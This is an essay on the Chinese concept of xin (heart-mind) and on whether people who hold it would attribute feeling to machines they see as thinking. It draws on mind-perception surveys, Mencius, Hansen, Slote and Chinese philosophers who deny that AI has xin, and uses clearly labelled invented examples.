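# The heart-mind concept (xin) and the judgement that machines think but do not feel

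## The pattern to be explained and the meaning of xin

Xin (心, roughly "shin") is the Chinese word for the heart. In ancient Chinese philosophical texts it also means the part of a person that thinks. English translators often write "heart-mind" because English has no everyday word for an organ that both thinks and feels. In psychological studies, Americans tend to say that robots and computer programs have some ability to plan and act but almost no ability to feel. One explanation is that Westerners habitually treat thought and emotion as separate. If that is right, people who hold the concept of xin should find it less natural to say that a machine thinks but does not feel. Several Chinese philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same concept.

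The argument joins experimental psychology to the study of classical Chinese texts, and it is easy to overstate what either of them has established.

### How people rate the minds of machines

Mind perception is the psychological study of which mental capacities people see in other beings. Its basic unit is the attribution, a person's judgement that a being has a given mental capacity, whether or not it does. Someone who says that a dog feels joy has made an attribution, which is evidence about the speaker rather than about dogs.

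The idea that people sort minds along a planning side and a feeling side goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a short article in *Science* by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). They ran online surveys about 13 characters: a frog, a pet dog, a young chimpanzee, a seven-week-old human fetus, a baby, a girl of five, a woman, a man, the respondent, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a woman who had recently died, God, and a robot, Kismet. Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or remembering things. Respondents saw the characters two at a time and marked on a five-point scale which of the pair had more of that capacity. Each survey included all 78 possible pairs. Six more surveys covered personal judgements, such as which character the respondent would save from destruction.

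Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys, an average of about 100 for each of the 24 questions. There were fewer than 2,399 respondents, because anyone could take several surveys or repeat one. Respondents came through links on psychology websites, so the sample was self-selected. Their average age was 30, and 64% were women, 78% White, 5% Asian and 70% Christian. Some lived outside the United States, so "American" describes the sample only approximately.

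Gray and colleagues calculated each character's average standing on each capacity, then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together into a few dimensions, called factors. If characters rank similarly on hunger and fear, for example, the method treats both capacities as signs of one underlying factor. Each capacity gets a "loading" on each factor, a number that works like a correlation. It is close to 1 if the capacity tracks the factor almost perfectly and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

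The analysis produced two factors. Gray and colleagues named the first experience, meaning the capacities to feel, such as pain, hunger, fear and joy. Hunger (.97), fear (.93) and pain (.89) had the highest loadings on it. They named the second agency, meaning the capacities to think, plan, remember and control oneself. Its highest loadings were for self-control (.97), morality (.93) and memory (.91).

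The usual figures for how much each factor explains are 88% of the variance for experience and 8% for agency, which makes agency look like an afterthought. Those are the shares before "rotation", a step in which the statistician turns the axes so that each capacity sits as close as possible to one of them. The published loadings belong to the rotated solution, and if one squares them and adds them up, the two factors come out level, at about 48% each. The 88% still tells us something. Most of the differences among these 13 characters ran along a single line, from beings with little mind of any kind to beings with a lot, and the second dimension picks up the few characters that sat off that line. (Other researchers have since proposed models with one, three and five dimensions.)

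Kismet was one of the characters off the line. Respondents read that it was a "sociable" robot that could perceive social signals and answer them with gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. The description did not mention feelings. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results, which placed Kismet between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old on agency and about level with the dead woman on experience. The scores are relative, since respondents only compared one character with another. Kismet's low experience score therefore shows that it lost nearly every comparison on feeling, which is slightly weaker than showing that respondents believed it felt nothing.

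Thought is the capacity in the survey that bears most directly on the claim that machines think but do not feel. Respondents judged which character was more capable of thinking, and their answers loaded almost equally on agency (.73) and experience (.68), as did those for consciousness (.69 and .71). The sharp contrast in these data is between hunger, fear and pain on one side and self-control, morality and memory on the other, which "thinking versus feeling" describes only loosely. The result is also a little awkward for the cultural explanation, because these mostly White and Christian respondents did not separate thinking very far from feeling when they judged the whole set of characters. This evidence is limited, because there were only 13 characters and most were animals or people, in whom thinking and feeling usually go together.

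Gray and colleagues tested whether different kinds of respondents saw minds differently. They split the sample by nine traits, including sex, age, religious belief, political party and dog ownership, and ran 234 comparisons. Of these, 23 were statistically significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Republicans, for instance, saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did. The nine traits did not include nationality or cultural background, so the founding study does not show whether its pattern is a Western one.

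Unlike Kismet, which babbled, today's systems hold conversations, so people might be expected to rate them differently. Ladak and colleagues surveyed 975 US residents, a sample that matched the national population by age, sex and ethnicity. The survey covered 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a plate, a rock, a river, a corporation, an ant and an adult human. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 entities on scales from 0 to 100, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. The agency score averaged two questions, on how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals and how far it can exercise self-control. The experience score averaged two more, on how far it can feel physical or emotional pain and how far it can feel physical or emotional pleasure.

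The AI systems' experience scores were very low, ranging from 4.86 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 16.87 for Jennie, a robot puppy designed to comfort people. Every AI system scored far below an ant. An adult human scored 96.93 and a plate 3.64. ChatGPT's score was statistically indistinguishable from those of a rock and a hard drive.

Agency scores were higher, but not by as much as the slogan suggests. Among the AI systems, they ranged from 21.85 for Jennie to 39.42 for Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4.01 and an adult human 93.72. Several AI systems scored about the same as a chicken, and all scored below an ant. In an earlier study that Ladak and colleagues describe, Jacobs and colleagues asked about eight real products, including Alexa, Siri and the humanoid robot Sophia, and respondents rated every one lower in agency than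 a frog.

So "credited with thinking" overstates how much agency people attribute to machines. Ladak and colleagues call the AI scores "low-to-moderate", and neither of their agency questions mentions thinking. Kismet's place above a chimpanzee in 2007 now looks like the odd result. Perhaps the description made Kismet sound more capable than it was, or perhaps forced comparisons on 18 capacities produce higher ratings for robots than two questions about plans and self-control. The studies differ in too many ways to tell, but the low rating for feeling is consistent across them.

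A cultural explanation has to account for the difference between the two scores, which this report calls the thinking–feeling gap (a machine's agency rating minus its experience rating). The gap is about 5 points for Jennie and at least 22 for Cicero, since no AI system scored higher than Jennie on experience. Because the gap varies at least fourfold with the kind of machine, even within one country and one survey, any comparison between countries has to hold the machine constant.

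These ratings are limited evidence for several reasons. Participants reacted to a picture and two sentences, and many of them did not know some of the systems. Familiarity may matter: Ladak and colleagues report that in another study by Jacobs and colleagues, people raised their ratings of ChatGPT on both agency and experience after seeing just three prompts with its replies. A minority may also think otherwise even when the average is near the bottom of the scale. In a nationally representative American survey by Anthis and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues also cite, 10% of respondents believed that ChatGPT is sentient. The systems also date from before April 2025, when the paper appeared. Machines have become much more capable since then, and these ratings don't show whether American opinion has changed accordingly.

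People seem to consider how much experience a thing has when they decide how to treat it. Across the 14 AI systems, a one-point rise in the experience rating went with a rise of 0.43 points in what Ladak and colleagues call moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly, compared with 0.20 points for a one-point rise in agency. These are correlations, but they fit the common intuition that a being's moral claim on us depends more on whether it can suffer than on how well it plans. All the participants lived in the United States, and Ladak and colleagues say that future work should look at other samples because attitudes to AI are known to differ between cultures.

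### What xin means

The character for xin began as a picture of a heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind (Heart-Mind) in Chinese Philosophy*, which covers about the sixth to the end of the third century BCE, both humans and animals have this organ, and it directs the body's behaviour. Classical writers gave it the functions of thinking (si 思), understanding (ming 明), knowing (zhi 知), intention (zhi 志, a different word with the same romanized spelling), emotion (qing 情) and desire (yu 欲).

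That list includes both agency and experience. Thinking and intention would count as agency, and emotion and desire as experience (in the 2007 survey, desire loaded .76 on experience). But the classical writers had a separate word for each item. They could distinguish thinking from feeling, and they assigned both to the same organ, the xin. To an English reader, "heart-mind" can suggest something stronger, a single undivided notion of "think-feeling".

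The philosopher's reason for the double translation is that ethical guidance in these texts comes from both the cognitive work of the mind and the emotions that English speakers assign to the heart. In *Mencius*, an annotated translation for students, Eno (2016) notes that it would sound odd in English to say that we do algebra in our hearts or love someone with all our mind. Speakers of ancient Chinese made no such distinction and used xin for the seat of all mental activity, which they believed was somehow located in the heart.

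But Eno adds that English speakers don't really believe in two organs either. When a woman says she knows in her heart that she made a mistake, everyone understands that this is the same kind of knowing as getting a sum right, and "heart" mostly signals that she also feels it in her body. If he is right, the contrast between "mind" and xin is partly one of vocabulary, and a difference in words doesn't by itself show a difference in belief. Eno avoids "heart-mind" and chooses "heart" or "mind" to suit the context. He leans towards "heart" because in many passages a judgement only counts if a feeling backs it up.

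Both sides of the word appear in the *Mencius*, a central book of Confucianism. It records the conversations and sayings of Meng Ke, a teacher who lived from roughly 380 to 300 BCE and whom Europeans later called Mencius. His followers assembled it, most likely after his death. Scholars cite its passages by book, half-book and chapter, so 6A15 is the fifteenth chapter in the first half of Book 6.

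In 6A15 the xin thinks. A questioner asks why some people become great and others small when all are equally human. Mencius replies that it depends on which part of themselves they follow. The ears and eyes do not think, so outside things cloud them and pull them along. The xin can resist this because, in Eno's translation, "The mind is an organ that thinks." Whether people grasp what matters depends on whether they use it, and once they take a stand on this greater part, the lesser parts cannot take over. Emotion plays no role in the answer, so the passage, read alone, could be mistaken for a European one about reason ruling the senses.

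In 2A6 the xin feels. Mencius claims that all people have a xin that cannot bear the suffering of others. To prove it, he argues that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel a jolt of alarm and pity. He rules out the selfish explanations that the person wants to win over the child's parents, earn praise from the neighbours or avoid the sound of screaming. Eno stresses that the suddenness is essential, since it leaves no time for calculation, and that the claim is about what everyone would feel, not what everyone would do.

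Both passages are about 心 (xin), but an English reader can easily miss this because the word is translated in different ways. Eno translates it as "mind" in 6A15 and "moral sense" in 2A6. Muller, in *The Book of Mencius*, uses "heart-mind" in the first and "heart" in the second. The Chinese Text Project's *Gong Sun Chou I* prints the Chinese of 2A6 beside James Legge's nineteenth-century English, where the pity for the child belongs to "a mind which cannot bear to see the sufferings of others".

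A single word can express more than one concept, however. English uses "heart" for both the organ and courage, but English speakers don't confuse the two. Xin may also have distinct meanings. Eno's glossary treats the xin of 2A6 as a related but distinct use, in which the word means a particular disposition to feel and respond rather than the whole organ. Later in the same chapter, Mencius lists four such dispositions, each the seed of a virtue. Pity grows into humanity, shame into righteousness, deference into ritual propriety, and the sense of right and wrong into wisdom. The first three look like emotions and the last looks like judgement, yet Mencius gives all four the same label and status. He probably would not have grouped them this way if he had thought of feeling and judging as separate faculties.

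Better evidence comes from how Mencius combines reasoning and emotion in 1A7, where he tries to persuade King Xuan that he is capable of ruling kindly. He reminds the king of an ox that was being led to ritual slaughter. The king saw it trembling, thought of an innocent person on the way to execution, and had a sheep sent in its place. Mencius asks how a man whose kindness reaches an ox can fail to extend it to his own people. The king has to think to follow this analogy. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Mencius also wants him to feel his earlier pity again and extend it from the ox to his subjects. On this reading, reasoning and emotion work together, and the pity already contains the thought that the creature is about to suffer and has done nothing to deserve it.

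The schools of the period shared the word *xin* but disagreed about what the organ should do, so there was no single Chinese doctrine of the mind. Mencius put it in command of the rest of the person. Of the two great Daoist books, the *Zhuangzi* demotes it to one of several organs that all deserve attention, and the *Daodejing* recommends emptying it of desires learned from society. The *Mozi*, the book of a school that rivalled the Confucians, discusses most of the same questions in terms of "knowing" and doesn't use the word *xin*.

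Modern scholars also disagree, mainly over whether early Chinese thinkers separated mind from body. Most hold that they did not. Roger Ames describes heart and body as aspects of one process of qi, the "vital energy" that, on the common Chinese view, makes up everything. Edward Slingerland calls such strong holism a myth. He cites, among other passages, a story in the *Zhuangzi* about piglets that run from their dead mother because they had loved whatever moved her body, not the body itself. This dispute is about whether a mind can be separated from a body, and resolving it would not settle whether thinking can be separated from feeling. Even Slingerland grants that the early Chinese mind was never immaterial. It was made of some finer stuff, continuous with the rest of the physical world, and was located in an organ in the chest.

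## The argument step by step and what it predicts

The cultural argument uses a concept from ancient texts to predict how people today will answer questions about machines. Nobody seems to have published it in full. Its parts come from specialists in Chinese thought, a philosopher of emotion and researchers who study attitudes to AI.

An Asia Times article on xin and Chinese AI comes closest. It calls xin the nearest Chinese equivalent of "consciousness" and asks what sort of consciousness Chinese AI would have, but its answer is about what programmers put into a machine, not what users see in one. It also says that people must cultivate xin and that the heart distinguishes humans from other forms of life, which gives readers little reason to attribute xin to a chatbot. *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* also comes close, but it compares how engineers in the North Atlantic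 and Japan build ideas about emotion into technology, so it too is about designers.

Put together from its parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Western observers separate cognition from affect, or thinking from feeling.
2. Because they separate the two, they can credit a machine with thought and still deny that it feels.
3. Xin treats thinking and feeling as the work of one faculty.
4. People who hold that concept will therefore pass from "it thinks" to "it feels".
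5. So they will credit capable machines with more feeling than Western observers do.

### The Western separation

In *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling*, Pessoa writes that Western thinkers have separated emotion from cognition for more than two thousand years and treated emotion as inferior. Dixon describes the two as traditional adversaries in *Brain vs heart*. Bryan Van Norden, a specialist in Chinese philosophy, dates the division later, saying in remarks on the linguistics blog Language Log that it became enshrined in Western thought after the Enlightenment and that xin straddles it. None of the three endorses the division.

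These claims differ in strength, and the argument works only if Western observers believe that something could think and feel nothing at all. It is not enough for them to believe that thinking and feeling are different and often conflict, because every mind could still have both. Michael Slote, an American philosopher who has urged Chinese colleagues to correct the rationalism of the West, argues in *Yin-Yang and the Heart-Mind* (2018) that the word "mind" and its Western equivalents imply that a psychology could function without any emotion.

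In an online discussion of Slote's work that he and Angle opened, Bai Tongdong of Fudan University is suspicious of such general claims about the West and suggests that rationalism may have become dominant only in modern times. Another participant points out that Aristotle thought passions involved beliefs and described the purest contemplation as a pleasure. The argument could still hold if the habit is recent, because a survey of living Americans requires only that they have it now. A bigger problem is that this evidence is about philosophers and words, and most survey respondents are not philosophers.

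A disagreement about robots illustrates the second premise. Pessoa argues that emotion helps to determine which objects and actions matter to a thinker, and he doubts that true intelligence can exist without it. One of his examples is a Mars robot that must plan alternative routes and choose between priorities. In *Getting Emotional* (2018), a reply on the blog Conscious Entities, the blogger accepts that the robot would have to plan but sees no reason why it would have to get emotional. The blogger evidently finds it easy to imagine the planning without the emotion.

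Treating thought and feeling as separate allows someone to judge that a robot thinks but does not feel, but it does not explain why they would. They could just as easily credit the robot with both, so denying it feeling requires a further reason, such as its lack of a living body. The separation does fit one pattern in the ratings. Reviewing earlier studies, Ladak and colleagues conclude that perceived agency varies more among AI systems than perceived experience does. If people's judgements of feeling closely followed their judgements of thinking, one would expect the two to vary by similar amounts.

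### Hansen on xin as one faculty

Chad Hansen, a philosopher who studies early Chinese thought, makes an unusually bold case for the third premise. In *Philosophy of Mind in China* he writes that Chinese "folk psychology" (the everyday theory people use to explain one another's behaviour) lacked a contrast between cognitive states, such as beliefs and reasoning, and affective states, such as desires and emotions.

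In the Western version, a woman opens the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside. The belief describes the world, the desire supplies a goal, and she needs both to act. According to Hansen, the xin guides action without separate beliefs and desires. It takes in a situation, assigns what it finds to categories and responds, and the categories already include guidance about what to do. The basic verdicts are shi, which means "this", "right" and assent, and fei, which means "not this", "wrong" and dissent. A verdict of shi therefore classifies a thing and favours it in the same act.

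Part of Hansen's evidence is grammatical. He says classical Chinese had no construction like "he believes that it is good". A writer would instead say something like "he goods it" or "he, with regard to it, deems good". The Chinese forms describe how a person regards a thing in the world, whereas the English form relates the person to a statement that could be true or false.

The grammar matters because the word xin, like the English "heart", proves little by itself. In the discussion that Bai and Angle opened, a participant says that a lack of words for distinguishing thinking from feeling would be better evidence. Hansen's point about grammar is closer to that kind of evidence, but it is only partial evidence because classical Chinese did have separate words for thinking, emotion and desire. Chinese philosophers seem to have lacked the habit of explaining an action by combining a belief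 with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that they did not explain behaviour by combining cognitive and affective factors.

Hansen makes another claim that could help the argument. On his account, early Chinese thinkers understood the xin as a set of dispositions to draw distinctions and act on them, and did not regard experience as private, inner content. A common Western doubt about machines is that one might behave exactly as if it were in pain but feel nothing. People without the idea of private, inner experience have less reason for that doubt, and a machine that draws distinctions and acts on them already does much of what a xin does. But these people would mean something different by "it feels pain", and a survey that records only a number would not detect the difference.

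Hansen's evidence is also much older than a modern survey, since he infers the folk psychology from texts and grammar more than two thousand years old. He reports that Buddhism later brought to China a basic opposition between reason and emotion, although he thinks it is unclear how much of the Buddhist philosophy of mind "took". Marxism arrived after that. Hansen's account therefore can't be used to determine whether people in China today still join thinking and feeling, which is a question for psychologists.

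### Why Slote thinks reasoning needs emotion

Slote claims that xin is a more accurate concept than the Western concept of mind, because no mind could function without emotion. He means this as a conceptual truth about any possible mind rather than a finding about human brains. The claim matters here because, if xin were only an old way of talking, people might drop it once they thought carefully about machines. Slote gives his reasons in his 2014 book *A Sentimentalist Theory of the Mind*, which Zaborowski reviews under the same title.

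Slote begins by arguing that to weigh an opponent's view fairly, a person has to see it from the opponent's standpoint and in a somewhat favourable light. He regards this as a kind of empathy. He also holds that people can empathise only with feelings. So if people can empathise with a belief, the belief must contain a feeling.

On Slote's view, to believe something is to favour one way of seeing the world over the alternatives. He considers favouring a positive emotion, usually too mild to notice, and thinks it shows when we get irritated because someone challenges our beliefs.

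Beliefs also guide action. Someone who believes a bridge is safe is ready to rely on that belief and walk across. Slote treats this readiness as part of believing, and he thinks it is emotional too. *The Yin/Yang of Pervasive Emotion* (Slote, 2021) restates the theory in updated Chinese terms, with yin as receptivity and yang as impulsion. In this version, heart-mind is entirely emotional, and belief, desire and rationality all rest on emotion.

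Critics have questioned each of these steps. Zaborowski asks whether we need to see a view in a favourable light to understand it accurately, or whether a clear light would do. He also notes that not all philosophers agree that we can empathise only with feelings. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of *A Sentimentalist Theory of the Mind* describes trying to consider students' views with an open mind, often without feeling even slightly attracted to them, and thinks that respect for the students as people is enough.

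The same reviewer answers the point about action with an analogy. Sugar makes bread rise faster because it feeds the yeast, but no part of the sugar is directed towards rising. A belief could likewise help to produce an action without containing any motivation. Irritation shows that people have feelings about their beliefs, but this doesn't make the beliefs themselves feelings. Philosophers still disagree about this. McGrath's *Belief as emotion* (2025) casts doubt on a similar theory by Miriam Schleifer-McCormick.

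Evidence from brain damage is mixed. Slingerland (2011), in *Of What Use Are the Odes?*, describes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's patients, who had damage to a part of the brain that processes emotion. They kept their memory, abstract reasoning and mathematical ability. Damasio used such cases to argue that good practical decisions depend on emotion, which supports Slote up to a point. But the abilities that survived are the ones people most readily associate with computers. (The cases don't refute Slote either, since the patients had not lost all emotion.)

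Slote's view is plausible for people, whose thinking usually comes with some feeling. It is much less secure as a claim about every possible thinker, which it would have to be to cover machines. Even if he is right, the feeling he finds in belief is very mild, whereas the survey questions are about pain, pleasure, hunger and fear. A reader who fully accepted Slote's view could decide that a chess program favours one move over another and still rate its capacity for pain at zero.

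### From "it thinks" to "it feels"

Hansen describes a concept of mind and Slote defends a theory of what minds are, but neither predicts what people will say about a robot. On Slote's theory, it would be sound to infer feeling from thinking, but people don't always draw sound inferences. The fourth premise, that people who hold the concept will actually draw this one, comes from neither Hansen nor Slote and is added by the argument.

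The argument is most plausible as a claim about what people assume by default. If one organ both thinks and feels, then a sign of thinking is a sign that the organ is present and working, so people expect it to feel as well. Some people may drop that assumption for a machine because it has no heart. People could also reason in the other direction, concluding that a machine does not think because it does not feel. The premises do not determine which inference people will make.

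People can reach the fourth premise without the concept of xin. Pessoa ties intelligence to emotion without it, so some Western respondents may make the same inference. The argument can therefore predict only a difference of degree between groups.

Some researchers expect Chinese people to see more feeling in machines for reasons other than xin. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024), which compares participants in the United States and China, suggests that a tradition of technological animism, roughly the idea that technology can have a spirit, may encourage Chinese users to perceive chatbots and voice assistants as having emotions. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) suggests that people in "interdependent" cultures, who see themselves as closely tied to others and to their surroundings, may treat AI products as active, alive and intelligent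 without likening them to humans. Neither explanation requires people to see thinking and feeling as joined, so a useful test has to distinguish both from the argument about xin.

### The argument as an equation

A simple equation makes the difference visible:

E = a + bA

Here A is how highly a respondent rates a machine's thinking, and E is how highly the same respondent rates its feeling. The coupling b is how much E rises when A rises by one point. The number a is the feeling the respondent would credit to a machine with no thinking at all. According to the cultural argument, b is larger among people who hold the concept of xin.

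Suppose a machine improves and a respondent's rating of its thinking rises from 4 to 8 on a ten-point scale. If b is 0.1, the rating of its feeling rises by 0.4 (4 × 0.1). If b is 0.6, it rises by 2.4. The table shows the same calculation for three groups, and all its figures are invented.

| Invented group | a | b | E when A = 4 | E when A = 8 | Gap (A − E) when A = 4 | Gap (A − E) when A = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
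| Weak coupling | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Strong coupling | 1 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Weak coupling, but readier to see minds in things | 3 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

When A is 4, the strongly coupled group and the group that is readier to see minds both rate the machine's feeling at 3.4, two points above the weakly coupled group. A researcher who asked about only that machine might attribute to the concept of xin a difference that has nothing to do with it. The two groups differ only when the machine improves, because the strongly coupled group's rating then rises to 5.8 while the other group's barely changes.

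People who are generally ready to see minds in things resemble the third group. Someone who senses a little spirit in everything, including a kettle, adds about the same amount to every object's feeling score, which raises a and leaves b unchanged. According to the literature summary in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), some studies suggest that people from countries such as China and Japan are more likely to attribute mind to robots than people from the United States, Germany or Italy. If those findings hold up, a higher a, a higher b or both could explain them, so a higher average doesn't by itself support the argument about xin.

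Strong coupling doesn't guarantee a high feeling score either. If the strongly coupled group rated a machine's thinking at only 1, it would rate its feeling at 1.6, which is below the 1.8 that the weakly coupled group gives a machine whose thinking it rates at 8. So the fifth premise requires both that b is high and that the people who hold the concept agree that the machine thinks.

The equation simplifies by assuming a steady slope. Respondents might attribute no feeling to a machine until it seemed to them really to think, and then attribute a lot all at once. Animism could also be less uniform than the kettle example assumes. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* predicts that it matters most for machines with more human-like features. If the more capable machines in a study also look or sound more human, this animism would make b look larger than it is. A fair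 test would therefore vary what the machine can do and keep its appearance and voice the same.

### Three predictions

The argument leads to three predictions about people who hold the concept of xin. Their ratings of machines' thinking and feeling should correlate more strongly, their ratings of feeling should rise more steeply as machines become more capable, and the gap between the two ratings should be smaller. One of these predictions can hold while another fails, though researchers could easily treat them as interchangeable.

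A correlation measures how closely the ratings follow a line, not how steep the line is. Suppose that A has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 in two invented groups. In the first group, b is 0.6, but other influences scatter the feeling ratings around the line with a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is about 0.77. In the second group, b is only 0.1, but the scatter has a standard deviation of just 0.1, so the correlation is about 0.89 even though the feeling ratings hardly rise as A increases. Habits of answering can also inflate a correlation. Some people give high numbers to everything, so they will rate both thinking and feeling highly even if they see no connection between them. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each person rate several machines and checking whether that person's two ratings rise together.

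A smaller gap is even harder to interpret. According to the equation, the gap equals (1 − b)A − a. A higher b makes it smaller, but so does a higher a, as the table shows, and so does a lower A when b is below 1. The weakly coupled group's gap is 6.2 for the machine whose thinking it rates at 8 and only 2.6 for the one it rates at 4. People who are unimpressed by a machine will therefore show a small gap, whatever concept of mind they hold.

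The steeper rise is the best test of the three because it measures b directly. To observe it, researchers must vary how capable a machine seems and measure how its feeling score changes. Comparing existing products isn't enough, because they differ in too many other ways. Ladak and colleagues describe a study of eight products, conducted by Jacobs and colleagues, in which the human-like robots Sophia and Atlas received the highest ratings for experience and agency. The robots' appearance, as well as their abilities, may have affected those ratings.

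Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran roughly the right kind of experiment. They wrote two descriptions of an imaginary assistant called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In one version, Corion acts independently and can change its own goals. In the other, it cannot switch itself on. The researchers randomly assigned 254 American adults to read one version and rate Corion on scales from 0 to 100. The independent version had an average autonomy rating of about 75, compared with about 12 for the other. It also scored about 30 points higher on sentience, which covered capacities such as feeling pain and perceiving with the senses. Sentience ratings therefore rose by a little under half a point for each point of autonomy.

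That figure is surprisingly large for a population that supposedly keeps thinking and feeling apart, but it is probably too high as an estimate of b. Autonomy is not the same as thinking, and both versions of Corion did the same intellectual work. The independent Corion also switched itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, which suggests that it could sense the breeze. Some participants may have raised their sentience ratings for that reason alone.

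In a second experiment, Pauketat and colleagues described Corion to 256 other Americans as either sentient or not sentient. The sentient version raised the sentience rating by about 63 points and the autonomy rating by about 37. These Americans therefore inferred autonomy from feeling more readily than feeling from autonomy, whereas the cultural argument is about inferring feeling.

Pauketat and colleagues also measured people's general tendencies to see human qualities in non-human things and to believe that AI systems can have souls. The autonomy description had a similar effect after they controlled for both. A study in China could measure the same tendencies to separate a general readiness to see minds from the coupling. For the argument to succeed, Chinese respondents who read matching descriptions would have to show a steeper rise in the feeling they attribute to AI than Americans do,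 and the rise among Americans may not be close to zero.

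## The opposite conclusion from the same concept

People who infer that a machine feels because it thinks assume that anything that thinks also feels. Someone who is sure that a chatbot feels nothing can use the same assumption to conclude that the chatbot doesn't really think. Both inferences are valid (logicians call them modus ponens and modus tollens), and the idea that thinking and feeling only come together supports both equally.

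The conditional rules out only a machine that thinks without feeling, which is roughly what American respondents describe. It leaves open whether the machine does both or neither, so people have to decide that from what they already believe about machines.

An invented example shows how the conclusion depends on those earlier beliefs. Anna and Ben both consider it 60% likely that a certain machine thinks but does not feel. They split the remaining 40% between the machine doing neither and doing both, with Anna favouring neither and Ben favouring both. Each then becomes convinced that nothing can think without feeling, so they drop the 60% possibility and scale up the other two in proportion. Anna now believes that the machine probably does neither, while Ben believes that it probably does both.

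| Invented person | Before: thinks only | Before: both | Before: neither | After: both | After: neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 60% | 5% | 35% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Ben | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | 25% |

Ben now believes that the machine probably feels, and Anna believes that it probably doesn't even think. Her belief in its feeling has risen a little, from 5% to 12.5%, while her belief in its thinking has collapsed from 65% to 12.5%. In this model, accepting the conditional never lowers anyone's belief in feeling and never raises their belief in thinking. The thinking–feeling gap closes from both ends, whereas the cultural argument expects only the feeling side to move. A person who had given a feeling machine no chance at all would stay at zero. (Real people grow up with a concept and don't adopt it overnight, so the example is only a rough guide.)

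Some Confucian writers probably start out closer to Anna. According to Loi (2026), in *Are AI Robots Human?*, Confucian theorists who write about robots often use the traditional "distinction between humans and things", which encourages them to class robots as things. But the Chinese word for a robot, *jiqiren* (機器人), combines "machine" and "human", and Loi thinks this name frames the robot in human-centred terms.

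Someone can also accept the conditional and draw neither conclusion, by distinguishing two senses of "think". Yang (2023), in *人工智慧是否「具有思想」？* ("Does artificial intelligence 'have thought'?"), argues that AI "can think" and has systematic knowledge but does not yet "have thought". For Yang, having thought requires a web of perceptual experience that is bodily and open to the world and to other people, so it implies a living body. Yang bases this on the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, not on xin, but someone who holds the concept of xin could make the same distinction. In a survey, they might say that a chatbot can plan and remember, and regard this as the machine's own kind of thinking, but they would say that it does not feel. Their ratings would look the same as an American's, even though they believe that real thinking always involves feeling.

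### Why some Chinese philosophers deny machines a xin

Xu Yingjin (2023), in *人工智能可能具有想象力吗?* ("Could artificial intelligence have imagination?"), reasons directly from a lack of feeling to a lack of understanding. Xu argues that ChatGPT cannot grasp the real meaning of expressions that depend on bodily feeling, because it has no body. A future machine with more of a body would still have part of this defect, Xu argues, because its material would differ from that of carbon-based life. Xu takes the framework from Miki Kiyoshi, a Japanese philosopher of imagination. The conclusion is fairly narrow, since a machine that cannot fully understand "a splitting headache" might still understand a proof.

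In *儒释心智体用论视角中的机器人有"心"论* (roughly, "The thesis that robots have xin, seen through Confucian and Buddhist theories of mind"), Zhang Jing (2022) of Southeast University in Nanjing examines two grounds for believing that robots can have the same xin as humans. One is that the mind has no subject, meaning no inner owner who does the thinking. The other is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. For a functionalist, pain might be whatever state is caused by damage and makes a creature protect itself.

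Together, the two grounds make a robot look like a good candidate for having a mind. If minds need no owner, the lack of an owner doesn't disqualify a robot. And if a mind is only what it does, a robot that does the same things has the same mind.

Zhang Jing rejects both. She takes from Confucianism a theory of the mind as a subject and its activity, and from Buddhism a theory that distinguishes *ti* (体), what a thing is in itself, from *yong* (用), what it does. A traditional illustration of ti and yong is a lamp and its light. She argues that mental activity has a subject within it and that a mind combines ti and yong, so its functions alone don't amount to a mind.

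A functionalist would reply that Zhang Jing has assumed the point in dispute, because functionalists deny that anything is left to add once all the functions are in place. Buddhists also deny that anyone has a permanent self, which makes the question of a subject harder. She needs a subject that is less than a permanent self but that a robot still lacks.

Even if both of her replies succeed, they only remove two reasons for thinking that robots have a human xin. She goes further and concludes that AI has no xin but is fit for use, and that the human xin determines whether its use does good or harm. She also calls for more research on machine-style "thinking" (her quotation marks), which resembles Yang's split. But in her argument the machine lacks the xin as a whole, and therefore lacks both real thinking and real feeling.

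Zhang Liang and Yu Quanlin argue mostly from Western philosophy of mind in *机器无心人有心* (2024), although the title, which means "Machines have no heart, people do", suggests an argument from xin. They begin with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought people cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat, because experience is subjective and a bat's senses are so unlike ours. Zhang and Yu add that people who can see and people blind from birth cannot picture each other's experience. They then ask how anyone could prove that a machine and a human understood each other's experience, even if the machine could sense the world.

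Zhang and Yu then consider whether science could explain every mental state in physical terms. They accept that it could explain the pain of a pinprick, and even a fear of heights. They find reactions to the full moon harder to explain. A Chinese person may feel the joy of a family reunion, a European may think of madness, and a traveller far from home may feel homesick. History and culture produced these reactions, and scientists cannot repeat that history in a laboratory to study them. They conclude that physical explanation cannot cover all of consciousness and that an unbridgeable gap remains between minds and machines.

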